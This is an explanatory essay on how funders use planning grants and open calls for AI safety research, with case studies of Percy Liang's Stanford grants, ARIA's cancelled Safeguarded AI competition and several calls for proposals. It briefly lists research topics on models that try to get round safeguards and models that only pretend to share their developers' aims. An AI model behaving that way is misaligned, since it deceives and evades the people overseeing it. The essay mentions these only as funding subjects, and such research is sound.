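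Staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined. Conversations like these take only the funder's time and can show whether a field is open to an idea, but they are less useful for finding out what someone would do with a grant. The planning grant to Percy Liang followed in March 2017.

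### What a few months of planning can show

By the time a funder considers a planning grant, it usually knows the general problem is important, but it may not know whether anyone can make progress on it, whether this person should lead the work, whether a team would join, or whether the researcher and the funder want the same thing. Planning helps the funder answer some of these questions much better than others.

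On tractability, Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving looks for a credible account of how the work would succeed, people with the right expertise, and the possibility of gradual progress even if the final goal is distant. A researcher can gather some evidence on all of these in a few months, for example by running a small experiment, asking whether a company will give access to its models, or checking whether another group has already done the work. It is much harder to find out whether a method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones, because those models don't exist yet. Negative findings from planning are therefore often more conclusive than positive ones.

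A scoping grant outside AI shows the difference between checking whether a project is feasible and checking whether it is valuable. Between 2008 and 2010, Save the Children ran a cheap preschool programme in rural Mozambique, which researchers tested in a randomised trial. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) wanted to find the same children as young adults and see whether preschool had raised their incomes, but nobody knew how many it could still find. GiveWell's *The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation* explains that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy split the $339,381 cost of finding out. If 3ie could expect to reach more than 80% of the group, the funders would consider another $2,159,330 for the full study, and if not, GiveWell would provide no further funding.

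The scoping work showed that researchers could probably do the full study. *Evaluating the Long-Run Returns to Early Child Education in Africa* (2026), the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, gives an expected sample of about 1,700 out of roughly 2,000 people and doesn't name the funder. The scoping work couldn't show whether preschool raises incomes. GiveWell had estimated only a 13% chance that, once the full study was finished, it would consider the programme more than ten times as cost-effective as cash.

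Planning shows more about the person, at least in some respects, because the funder sees whether the recipient meets deadlines, reports problems early and changes the plan after talking to critics. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* similarly notes that some internships cost a company more than the intern's work is worth but show it whom to hire. The comparison is imperfect because an intern usually does a version of the real job, whereas someone can write an excellent plan and still be bad at managing ten researchers or sticking with a difficult research problem for three years.

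It is harder to learn whether a team can be hired. The recipient can ask people whether they would join, but few will leave a good job for an organisation that may never get funding. Karnofsky expected consultants and programme officers to be more interested in working with a funder that seemed ready to fund a cause, and the same is probably true of researchers. A small, tentative grant may therefore make hiring look harder than it would be with full funding, and the funder could reject a project because of a problem its own caution created. The funder can reduce this risk by telling candidates how much money would follow and under what conditions.

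A few months is usually enough to find out whether the funder and the researcher agree on what matters. Disagreements they miss in friendly conversation show up when they have to choose milestones and decide what to cut from a budget. One may want a tool that companies can use next year, while the other wants to understand why models behave as they do. This test is imperfect because the researcher can guess which aim is more likely to get funded.

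### Putting a value on the answer

Economists have a standard way to decide whether information is worth its cost. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, explain it for people who decide which medical treatments and studies to fund. A decision-maker who cares only about the average result should choose whatever looks best now, however uncertain it is. Uncertainty matters when deciding whether to find out more before choosing. The formula is:

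*Value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now.*

The funder doesn't know in advance what it will learn. To get the first term, it works out its best choice for each possible finding, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each finding is.

Suppose a research grant costs $1.3 million. If the research direction is good, the results are worth $4 million to the funder, and otherwise they are worth nothing. The funder thinks there is a 30% chance that the direction is good. On average the grant would produce $1.2 million of value, $100,000 less than it costs, so the funder's best choice for now is to decline, which has a value of zero.

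The funder could first make a planning grant, which costs $40,000 including staff time. Planning has a 0.8 chance of giving a good sign if the direction is good and a 0.2 chance if it is bad.

Of 100 such proposals, 30 would be good and 70 bad. A good sign would come from 24 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones. The funder would pay $49.4 million for all 38 and get 24 successes worth $96 million. It would gain $46.6 million, which is $466,000 for each of the 100 proposals, or $426,000 after the cost of planning.

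The sign can be useful without being very reliable. In the example, more than a third of the large grants still go to bad directions, and the funder misses six good ones. A perfect test would be worth $810,000 per proposal, and this rough one provides a little over half of that.

A more confident funder might put the chance of a good direction at 0.8. The large grant would then be worth $1.9 million more than it costs, on average, and the funder would make it without any planning. A bad sign would lower the chance to 0.5, but the grant would still be worth $2 million on average, which is more than its $1.3 million cost. The funder would make the large grant whichever sign it saw, so the information is worth nothing and the planning grant wastes $40,000.

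| Chance at the start | Sign from planning | Chance of that sign | Chance the direction is good after the sign | Average gain or loss from the large grant | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Good | 0.38 | 0.63 | +$1,226,000 | Pay |
| 0.3 | Bad | 0.62 | 0.10 | −$913,000 | Decline |
| 0.8 | Good | 0.68 | 0.94 | +$2,465,000 | Pay |
| 0.8 | Bad | 0.32 | 0.50 | +$700,000 | Pay |

With these numbers, planning is worth something only if the starting chance is between about 0.11 and 0.66. Below that range, the funder declines even after a good sign. The information is worth most, about $527,000, at a starting chance of 0.325, where paying and declining look equally good to the funder. Planning grants are therefore best suited to proposals that divide a funder's staff. They probably won't change decisions about the most exciting proposals.

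Information is also worth more when the later decision is larger. GiveWell gives the example of someone choosing between five coffee shops. Trying them all makes sense if they are near the office and the person will buy coffee every day for a year, but not if the person is in another city for a weekend. If the large grant in the earlier example cost $130,000 and a success were worth $400,000, the information would be worth $46,600, barely more than the cost of planning.

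GiveWell does this kind of calculation for real grants. *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown's slides about GiveWell's research funding, works through a trial that costs $2 million. GiveWell measures the good a programme does as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money away as cash. It sees a 30% chance that the trial will lead it to move $10 million a year for ten years from programmes at 10 times cash to one at 11 times cash. The improvement is small, but it would apply to $100 million. After discounting later years, the trial is worth about 12 times cash, which makes it a better use of the $2 million than funding programmes directly.

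Brown also describes trials that led GiveWell to spend more or less on a programme. A $4 million trial found that small payments to parents in Nigeria raised vaccination rates by more than GiveWell had expected, and over $100 million in further grants followed. GiveWell also paid $250,000 towards a trial of a programme called No Lean Season, which turned out to be about half as cost-effective as GiveWell had thought. The trial probably stopped GiveWell from spending $5 million a year on it. Brown chose these cases to illustrate the method, so they are weak evidence of how often a study changes nothing.

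The approach has become a large part of GiveWell's work. According to its *Podcast Episode 26*, GiveWell made 18 grants in 2025, totalling about $39 million, specifically to improve later funding decisions. In one case, it paid GiveDirectly for scoping work, then for pilots of three ways to increase the economic effect of its cash transfers. Even so, Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025), in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*, treat the calculation of what information is worth as only one input in deciding whether to fund research.

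### Where real grants break the model

The example assumes that the funder can put a dollar value on success. For research on AI risk, the $4 million would be a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If a good direction were worth $40 million, the funder would pay for the research even after a bad sign, and the planning grant would again be worth nothing. People who fund work on AI risk often think success would be extremely valuable. Taken literally, the model implies that they should skip the planning and pay for the research.

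That advice changes if money is limited. Suppose another proposal would certainly turn the same $1.3 million into $8 million. The $40 million idea still looks better at first, with an average value of $12 million. After a bad sign, its average value falls below $4 million, so the funder switches to the other proposal. Being able to switch makes the information worth about $2.6 million. The funder then has to ask whether this grant is better than the next one, which is how GiveWell sets up its own calculation.

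The $40,000 includes the cost of the investigator's hours, but at Coefficient Giving those hours may be worth far more than the investigator is paid for them. If the investigator could use the same time to find a different grant that gains more than $426,000 on average, the planning grant is a mistake even though it passes the test. This is another reason to approve planning grants quickly and to drop the ones that need close supervision.

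The model also assumes that planning has error rates that don't depend on what anyone wants. But the recipient usually writes the report that the funder uses to decide whether to give them the large grant. If this makes people with bad directions more persuasive, raising their chance of producing an encouraging report from 0.2 to 0.6, the value of the information falls from $466,000 to $102,000. If every good direction and nine in ten bad ones produced an encouraging report, the report would be worth nothing, because the funder should decline even after reading it. Reports can be too encouraging without anyone lying, because people who have spent months on a plan tend to believe in it.

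The Mozambique grant had the same conflict of interest, since 3ie measured how many people it could find and stood to receive about $2.2 million if the number was high enough. In its original proposal, 3ie expected to reach 82% of the group, which GiveWell thought might be optimistic after more than ten years without contact. The figure in the registry works out to about 85%. But GiveWell had set the threshold in advance, 3ie had to search for a random sample of the group, and the full study will show whether the estimate was right. The funders could rely on this result more than on a general statement that the project looked promising.

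AI planning grants rarely produce a single number like that. Open Philanthropy's grant to CNAS to explore possible governance projects, for example, had no obvious threshold for success. A funder can still write down beforehand what would make it decline, or ask someone with no stake in the project to read the plan. A recipient is also more likely to report bad news if doing so won't hurt its chances of getting funding for a different idea.

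Outside reviewers may share the funder's mistakes, though. In 2016, Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", in which its closest advisers and the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good) reinforced its belief that AI risk was important. If the researcher, the reviewer and the investigator all learned about the subject from the same people, three favourable opinions may contain little more information than one. Karnofsky also worried that people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. Similarly, researchers given a planning grant on a new risk will tend to report that it deserves more work.

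Information only helps if the funder acts on it, and it is harder to turn people down after working with them for months. In the first example, a funder that always went on to make the large grant would lose $140,000 on average, so it would do better not to consider the proposal at all. A funder may also choose to pay for information it could get free. GiveWell leaned towards making a learning grant whenever it valued an organisation's help enough to pay for it, even if it thought it could get the same access without a grant. That may be fair to the organisation and good for the funder's reputation, but if the access would have been free, the grant doesn't buy any new information.

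Another simplification makes planning look worse than it is. In the model, planning reveals whether a direction is good but doesn't improve it. A real planning grant might help a researcher drop a weak part of the project or find a better collaborator. With a starting chance of 0.8, the information was worth nothing. But if planning raised that chance to 0.82, the large grant would be worth $80,000 more on average, twice what planning cost. Karnofsky had this in mind in 2013, when one aim of the exploratory grants was to help people and organisations become able to use more money later.

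Planning can also prevent expensive commitments that are hard to undo. Fenwick and colleagues make this point about medical treatments that need new buildings or equipment. It can be better to give these treatments only to patients in a study until the results are in, although other patients then have to wait. Founding a research organisation involves similar commitments, since people leave their jobs and sign leases. Waiting has drawbacks in philanthropy too, and Tuna regrets having waited for more data before acting on lead poisoning.

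Finally, the model counts only one later decision, though a grant can inform others. GiveWell expected the Mozambique work to show how much it costs to trace people after a long gap, which would help it judge other studies even if this one went no further. A planning grant in AI could similarly show how long it takes to get access to a company's unreleased models. To benefit, the funder needs to record the answer where the next grant investigator will find it.

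## How a first grant feeds the next decision

The best-documented planning grant in AI risk went to Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University. Open Philanthropy gave him $25,000 in March 2017 and a much larger grant two months later. Open Philanthropy said the first grant would let him spend significant time on the process of deciding whether to make the second.

The $25,000 grant paid for Liang's time and did not require any research. An ordinary investigation now takes a recipient 20 hours, which at this grant size would come to $1,250 an hour. Open Philanthropy presumably either expected much more than 20 hours of work or wanted to show a busy professor that it was serious.

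### From $25,000 to $1.3 million

Open Philanthropy asked Liang to describe the problems he planned to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. Liang proposed to begin with some of these four topics:

- robustness against adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make a model fail;
- verification that a machine learning system's implementation is correct;
- "knowing what you don't know", or building models that report accurately how uncertain they are;
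- supervision in natural language, where people specify a system's goals through dialogue in English or an engineered language.

Liang thought that experiments could show whether this work was making progress. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, though this would be much harder to check. Another hope was that the work would show how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to those risks, and so draw more good researchers into the field.

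Two technical advisers reviewed the proposal for Daniel Dewey, the grant investigator. Both were largely positive and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy decided not to settle these disagreements first, because they came down mostly to different intuitions about which research directions were promising, and staff could easily imagine coming to agree with Liang. Dewey had already doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him it was likely to be useful. Open Philanthropy therefore left the agenda fairly open and planned to continue the discussion during the grant with its advisers, other grantees and other AI research organisations.

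The planning didn't pick a research direction. When it ended, Open Philanthropy was still unsure about the topics, but it was "highly confident" that Liang understood and shared its interests and values. Leaving the topics open makes sense if a funder trusts a researcher's judgement more than its own guesses about what to study.

Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* dates the larger award to May 2017. The $1,337,600 grant ran from July 2017 to July 2021, at roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year. It supported about three graduate students and Liang, who planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the work.

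Open Philanthropy planned to get a detailed update every six months, with more casual conversations about once a month if both sides had time. Its questions were broad, such as how the research was going overall and whether the team's priorities had changed. Renewal would depend on the advisers' evaluation of the work, Liang's proposed next steps, and how well the programme had brought students into the field. Staff were optimistic and thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that Liang decided alignment research didn't suit him or his students.

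None of these tests had a threshold, unlike the scoping study in Mozambique, where the funders named a percentage in advance. That was probably unavoidable, because nobody could have known in 2017 how much progress on uncertainty estimates would justify another few years of funding. Karnofsky (2015), in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, had already argued for long-term or very general goals in many kinds of grant, and for tolerating a lot of uncertainty along the way. But without a threshold, an optimistic funder can nearly always conclude that a capable professor has passed.

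In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Liang's group another $1.5 million over three years for research on AI safety and alignment. This came to $500,000 a year, about 50% more than the annual amount of the first grant. The short public description repeats two of the aims from 2017, technical progress and a supply of younger researchers. It does not evaluate the first grant, so outsiders can see that Open Philanthropy renewed its support but not how well it thought the earlier work had gone.

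A third large grant, of $2,937,000, paid for a benchmark of the cybersecurity capabilities of AI agents based on language models. Liang led the project, but Open Philanthropy funded it through a request for proposals and didn't describe it as a renewal. Its subject is also fairly different from the four topics of 2017. Liang's record with the funder may well have helped, but there is little reason to credit the planning grant.

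### What the $25,000 contributed

A $25,000 planning grant preceded the $5.8 million grant, but no public record shows that it changed any decision. Open Philanthropy wrote its description of the planning grant after recommending the larger one, so the description doesn't show what staff expected beforehand. It published no estimate of how likely it was to approve the larger grant, and no list of findings that would have led it to decline.

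Some signs suggest that Open Philanthropy was leaning towards yes. It described Liang's grant as one of a number it planned to make to top AI researchers. Liang already had a research group and a university post, so there was less to find out about him than about someone starting an organisation. If staff were already 80% sure, the planning may have had no realistic chance of changing their minds.

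The planning grant could still have been good value. It was about 2% of the larger one, so it only had to make the research slightly better to pay for itself. Writing down why each problem mattered may have improved the research that much, as may the advisers' criticism. Paying may also have been the only way to get enough of Liang's attention. These are reasonable guesses, but a 2% improvement in a four-year research programme is far too small for outsiders to detect.

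### A competition with a paid planning phase

A case is more informative if the funder announces the larger sum first, pays people to plan for it, and then explains its decision in public. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, started a competition like this in 2025. It was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aimed to produce mathematical guarantees of safety. The idea was to keep a powerful AI system contained and use it to build narrower tools, such as ones for running infrastructure, with proofs that each met a safety specification.

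Technical Area 2 (TA2) was the machine learning part of the programme. ARIA wanted a single nonprofit to do all of it, with a grant of £18 million. In an early form, ARIA had invited expressions of interest from people who might develop a new organisation to do this work. In April 2025, the call for TA2's first phase, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a total of £1 million.

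Each team would get enough to pay one or two full-time people for three and a half months to write a proposal for the £18 million. ARIA required almost nothing else, so each team's deliverable for the first phase was in effect its application for the second. Five equal shares would have been £200,000 each, about 1% of the main award.

ARIA said that paying for the first phase would let more teams develop a careful proposal and make the large award less risky. The second application was supposed to run to 30–50 pages, which is too long for most people to write in their spare time. Up to 40 of those pages could be about the organisation, including its legal form, board, security and long-term income. ARIA cared about these because the technology could do harm if someone misused or stole it. Teams could use first-phase money for legal and accounting advice on setting up the nonprofit, costs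 that ARIA doesn't normally cover. They could also have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with the programme director, David Dalrymple, and the scientific director, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The rules dealt well with the problem of hiring for an organisation that may never get funding. ARIA suggested that applicants for the £18 million submit letters from people who would join if the team won the award. It also required evidence that other funders would add at least £3.6 million on the same condition. This let teams test whether they could hire and raise money before anyone had to leave their job.

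ARIA also avoided tying itself to the teams it had paid. Anyone could apply for the second phase, and ARIA warned from the start that it might fund nobody. People who had missed the first deadline could still send a short proposal and, if it was good enough, get meetings but no money. ARIA also reserved the right to pass general ideas about governance from one team to another, so a good idea from a losing team could still improve the winner's plan.

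ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a second call with the same main title, opened the competition for the £18 million on 25 June. By then ARIA had funded "a handful of teams", which the call doesn't name. Applications were due on 1 October, and ARIA expected to choose a winner by December.

ARIA never chose a team. Around the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably not select one. One of them, the chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. Many of the capabilities that the £18 million was supposed to produce now seemed likely to arrive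 soon without it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists the original TA2 as cancelled.

ARIA risked £1 million on planning and avoided spending £18 million on work it had come to think much less valuable. But the reason Dalrymple gave came from outside the planning phase. ARIA would have learned the same thing about AI progress by waiting six months without paying anyone. The planning phase was useful here mainly because it delayed the large commitment.

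The teams' work may have contributed more than Dalrymple mentioned. ARIA had asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on each technical objective, and to predict how much general AI progress would improve those results by the end of 2027. Good answers would have shown directly how much a specialised team could add. But Dalrymple didn't refer to any answers, and may have made the decision before reading them.

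The saving also leaves out the applicants' costs. The paid teams had spent months on plans for an organisation that ARIA would no longer fund, and some had presumably asked other funders for conditional promises. Anyone who applied without first-phase money had done the same work at their own expense. The plans may still be of some use, because ARIA let applicants publish their answers about governance, and some of those would suit other organisations that handle dangerous technology.

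ARIA later dropped a second competition, for applications of the technology in areas such as supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the first-phase projects in that area could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. One of these projects, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. That work is useful to drug companies whether or not ARIA funds a second phase, while a 50-page plan for a nonprofit that won't exist is much less likely to be useful for anything else.

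### What can happen when a grant ends

ARIA's teams were waiting for one decision on a fixed date. Foundations have more options and often don't publish their detailed rules. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* sets out the rules for one programme, though its AI teams may do some things differently.

| Outcome | Rule in the farm animal welfare programme | What appears in a grants database |
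|---|---|---|
| The grant ends as planned | One-off project grants are usually non-renewable, and the recipient needs to do nothing more | Only the original grant |
| Renewal | Staff aim to begin the investigation at least three months before the grant ends | A new grant |
| Non-renewal with an exit grant | Often one more year at the same annual level, at the funder's discretion | The exit grant |
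| Non-renewal without an exit grant | No further money | Only the original grant |

To apply for a renewal, a recipient sends a budget and goals for the next two years, along with its main achievements and evidence of progress. It can ask for more money than before, but must also submit a budget no larger than the current one, so staff have to compare expanding the work with continuing it. Staff don't use any legally required written reports in the decision, so the evidence comes from applications, calls and emails, which funders seldom publish.

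The rules for renewals and exit grants fit planning grants poorly. Hardly anyone wants to pay for the same planning twice, so a successful planning grant leads to a follow-on grant many times larger. Liang's follow-on grant was more than 50 times the size of his planning grant, which is too large an increase for Coefficient Giving's shortened approval of renewals. Exit grants don't fit either, because someone who has spent two months on a plan doesn't need a year to adjust to losing the funding.

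The farm animal programme also makes a few "experimental" grants, which are closer to exploratory grants in AI. They are worth up to $300,000, last up to two years and can't be renewed. Recipients don't have to submit a budget, and staff check in only once. Coefficient Giving tells recipients when a grant will be experimental. As with scoping studies, recipients have less reason to exaggerate when they can't renew, but a single check-in gives the funder little opportunity to ask what went wrong.

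In AI, renewals are one of the main ways recipients get money. A Coefficient Giving call on AI governance offered grants of one to two years, with possible renewal or expansion for successful projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a staff member there, describes a special focus on scaling up the best performers. But the shortage of staff also delays some renewals, so outsiders can't tell whether a long gap after a first grant means the funder was busy or was politely refusing.

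Exit grants are easier to see, because they involve another payment. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, which does research, advocacy and fieldbuilding. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* describes it as about one year of operational support, following an earlier grant in April. It doesn't give a reason for ending the funding, and neither does Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. Another funder deciding whether to step in would want to know whether Open Philanthropy was disappointed with the work, expected the centre to find money elsewhere, or had changed its own strategy.

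### The grants that led nowhere

Grants databases record payments but not the decisions that planning grants lead to. If the funder approves a follow-up grant, a second payment appears in the database and staff have a good reason to mention the first, but a refusal adds no new entry.

Open Philanthropy publishes some planning grants with no known follow-up, such as the one to CNAS, which was almost the same size as Liang's. The grant's entry doesn't record whether CNAS proposed nothing, made a proposal that Open Philanthropy rejected, or used the planning for one of its later grants. Anyone trying to learn from the grant would have to ask the people involved.

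Many other failures are harder to find. Suppose a funder makes 20 planning grants and five lead to large grants. A researcher who searches the public record finds all five successes, because the later grants refer back to them. The researcher finds only five of the 15 failures, because the rest have uninformative titles or were unpublished contracts, and would conclude that half of planning grants succeed when the true figure is a quarter. Nobody outside the funders has the information to work out the real numbers.

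Some successful grants also look like failures because another funder paid for the later work. In 2015 Karnofsky described giving new teams $100,000–250,000, enough for a small group to work for a year or two, so that they could build a track record and raise more money later. He was happy for the later money to come from Open Philanthropy or from someone else. If it came from someone else, the first grant would look like a failure in Open Philanthropy's own records.

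Grant descriptions have also become less informative, at least in Liang's case. Karnofsky wrote in 2015 that grant write-ups generally discussed plans for follow-up. The description of Liang's 2017 grant has a section on follow-up plans and another on the funder's reservations, but the description of the 2021 grant has neither. Long write-ups take staff time, and a funder making hundreds of grants a year can't produce one for each.

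Recipients also see what a funder plans to publish about them. Stanford and CNAS staff each reviewed the description of their planning grant before it went online. This review catches mistakes but makes funders less likely to write frankly about a disappointing grant. Funders also have a fair reason for discretion, because a new group would find it harder to raise money if its first funder announced that it had read the group's plan and declined to fund it.

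Other funders lose out when a funder keeps its doubts about a grantee to itself. In the discussion of Coefficient Giving's staff shortage, the author mentioned knowing specific things that made them pessimistic about some of SFF's grantees. A commenter replied that it would be very useful to share some of this with SFF. Sharing it privately would avoid most of the harm to those grantees, and would be quick if staff had already written down their reasons.

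The missing failures make planning grants look better than they are at finding projects to fund, but they also hide much of the benefit. In the earlier example of a $1.3 million research grant, a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that the research direction is good would make the large grant without any planning. Planning can help only by producing a bad sign that leads the funder to refuse, which would be worth $250,000 per proposal on average, but refusals leave no trace in a grants database. If Open Philanthropy was already inclined to fund Liang, then planning made little difference to the decision in the best-documented case.

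ARIA's refusal is public because ARIA had named the sum, the deadline and the possibility of funding nobody before anyone applied. Even so, it used the word "pivot" when it announced the decision. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) lists "pivoting elements" of the programme among the ways ARIA reshaped its portfolio that year. In the same report, the chair, Matt Clifford, argues that programme directors need the freedom to stop projects and "redirect funding when things don't work out". Few foundations run competitions this formal, but they could make their planning grants nearly as informative by adding a line to each grant's entry a year later, stating whether the recipient submitted a larger proposal and whether anyone funded it.

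## Calls for proposals as a way to survey a field

A planning grant gives a funder information about one project, while an open call for proposals can cover a whole field. The applications show who would work on which problems and roughly how much money they would want, and the funder can compare them before funding any. But researchers tend to propose what they think the funder wants, so a call can give a misleading picture of the field.

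### The first call, in 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then an all-volunteer organisation in Boston, issued the first formal call for AI safety research in early 2015. It had just held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, after which Elon Musk promised it $10 million. FLI planned to spend about $6 million of this in the first round, on research projects and on new centres for policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and FLI chose 37 teams. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) put the planned total at about $7 million.

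Open Philanthropy provided $1,186,000 of the money, partly to get a say in the process. Howie Lempel, a programme officer, and Dario Amodei, an outside adviser, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising ones unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least another $1 million. Its representatives attended the review panel's final meeting in June and concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on its decision. They settled on the final sum after seeing what the field had to offer, and it covered everything the panel considered strongest.

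Staff wanted variety because they thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter. The winning projects covered machines that learn what people want by watching them, human control of autonomous weapons, and the economic effects of AI. Staff had low confidence in their preferences, but the directions they liked best included robustness to changes of context and well-calibrated uncertainty. Percy Liang's proposal to Open Philanthropy two years later was on similar topics.

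The call also gave some idea of how many good projects needed funding. About eight of the 37 would have fallen below the cut-off without Open Philanthropy's contribution, according to Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). When staff read the first-year reports from those eight, six projects seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is a decent record for the projects nearest the cut-off, so FLI probably received more reasonable proposals than it could fund. But eight reports are weak evidence, especially since the recipients wrote them.

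The same review was more cautious about the round as a whole. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the call and later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Staff had also become more worried that some researchers were presenting work as AI safety when they would have done it anyway, which means that counting applications can overstate interest in a subject.

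The budgets were even harder to interpret. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than staff would have expected one graduate student to cost. But FLI had told finalists that bids under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing, and suspected that pressure to keep budgets low had contributed to some strong teams at leading institutions dropping out between rounds. That pressure may also partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. FLI's advice may therefore largely account for any impression from the list of winners that safety research was cheap or that deep learning researchers weren't interested.

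Musk's money added another distortion. FLI had to pay it out evenly over three years, so staff asked some applicants with shorter projects to spread their funding over a longer period.

Working through another organisation also made the information less reliable. FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's money, so it had a reason to make the applications look strong. Before the second round, FLI polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. Open Philanthropy could check the estimate only because FLI had shared the applications.

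Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money, but was less sure it had been worth the substantial time it took. Open Philanthropy later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to help run a further call for technical research.

### Forty million dollars and 21 topics

Ten years after FLI's call, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran a much larger one of its own, inviting proposals for technical AI safety research until 15 April 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants could ask for money for anything from running experiments on commercial AI models to starting a research organisation.

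Staff listed 21 research areas and marked the ones they liked most and least.

| Mark | Areas | What the mark meant | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 8 | Staff were especially eager to fund this work | Testing whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to get round them; experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims |
| None | 10 | Staff wanted to fund it but had no special preference | Erasing dangerous knowledge from a model; finding out whether models have stable values |
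| Dagger | 3 | Staff set a high bar | Model designs that are easier to understand; clearer thinking about the risks; entirely new ways to align AI far more capable than people |

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. If staff liked it, they asked for more detail on the research plan, timeline and budget. For a small grant, those details and a short video call would probably be enough. Larger grants needed more discussion, and staff hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

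Open Philanthropy described the call as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding", so it encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. Someone who might take a job in industry, for example, could ask for money to set up a university laboratory. The launch post, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, also encouraged people to apply if they were unsure whether their project fitted. Encouraging uncertain applicants is a good way to find researchers who are undecided about entering the field, but it also brings in applications that will never turn into projects.

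The experiment mattered because the team didn't know whether it was short of staff or short of good projects. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical safety grants. But when staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants there were. A funder should hire more grantmakers if good proposals are piling up unread, but if excellent projects are scarce, hiring won't help much and it should spend more on training researchers or starting organisations.

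The call's page doesn't give the number of applicants, a list of awards or a conclusion about demand. The closest thing to a conclusion is in a job advert from late 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, which mentions "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. The team had only three grantmakers and was having to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. With more staff, it hoped to reopen the call and keep it open for longer, perhaps permanently.

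The timetable also suggests that the team had more to read than it could handle. Staff dropped their July deadline for full proposals so that submissions would arrive more evenly, and said they would consider proposals into August and September, but by an increasingly high standard. In November, the job advert still mentioned applications from the call as an example of what new recruits might evaluate.

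This evidence suggests that staff time was the tighter limit, at least by the end of 2025. Favaloro's impression could still be right, because a team can have too many promising proposals to read and still find few excellent ones. The jump in the team's total spending that year doesn't resolve the question either, because the total included support for established groups such as Redwood Research and grants that staff initiated themselves.

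Other funders would have learned much more from a few figures like those that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published for the first round of its alignment fund. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 for full applications and announced 60 grants, about 7% of the total, compared with about 12% in FLI's call. The figures show that far more people are willing to apply for alignment money than in 2015. They don't show how many of the roughly 700 applications rejected at the first stage were worth funding, which a donor considering a second fund would most want to know.

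What researchers ask for also depends on what they think they can get. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) describes a case from about a year earlier, in which the researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical safety team, for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. A survey of demand would have recorded that request. Mendel encouraged a bigger plan, and eventually gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to try to found something ambitious in software verification. They started a company, and told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

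Some calls deal with this by stating grant sizes in advance. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a listing for a Schmidt Sciences call, describes one tier of grants up to $1 million and another from $1 million to $5 million or more. Applicants then know that large plans are welcome, but the funder still doesn't learn what they would have asked for without the tiers.

### What happened to later calls

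Coefficient Giving hoped to keep its call on AI governance open indefinitely, unless staff were too busy to review the applications. The call covered six areas, including law, company policy and international agreements. Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on the expression of interest, and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours. If 100 people each spent an hour on the expression of interest and staff invited 20 to continue, the applicants would spend 140–220 hours in total. Full proposals from all 100 would take 200–600 hours.

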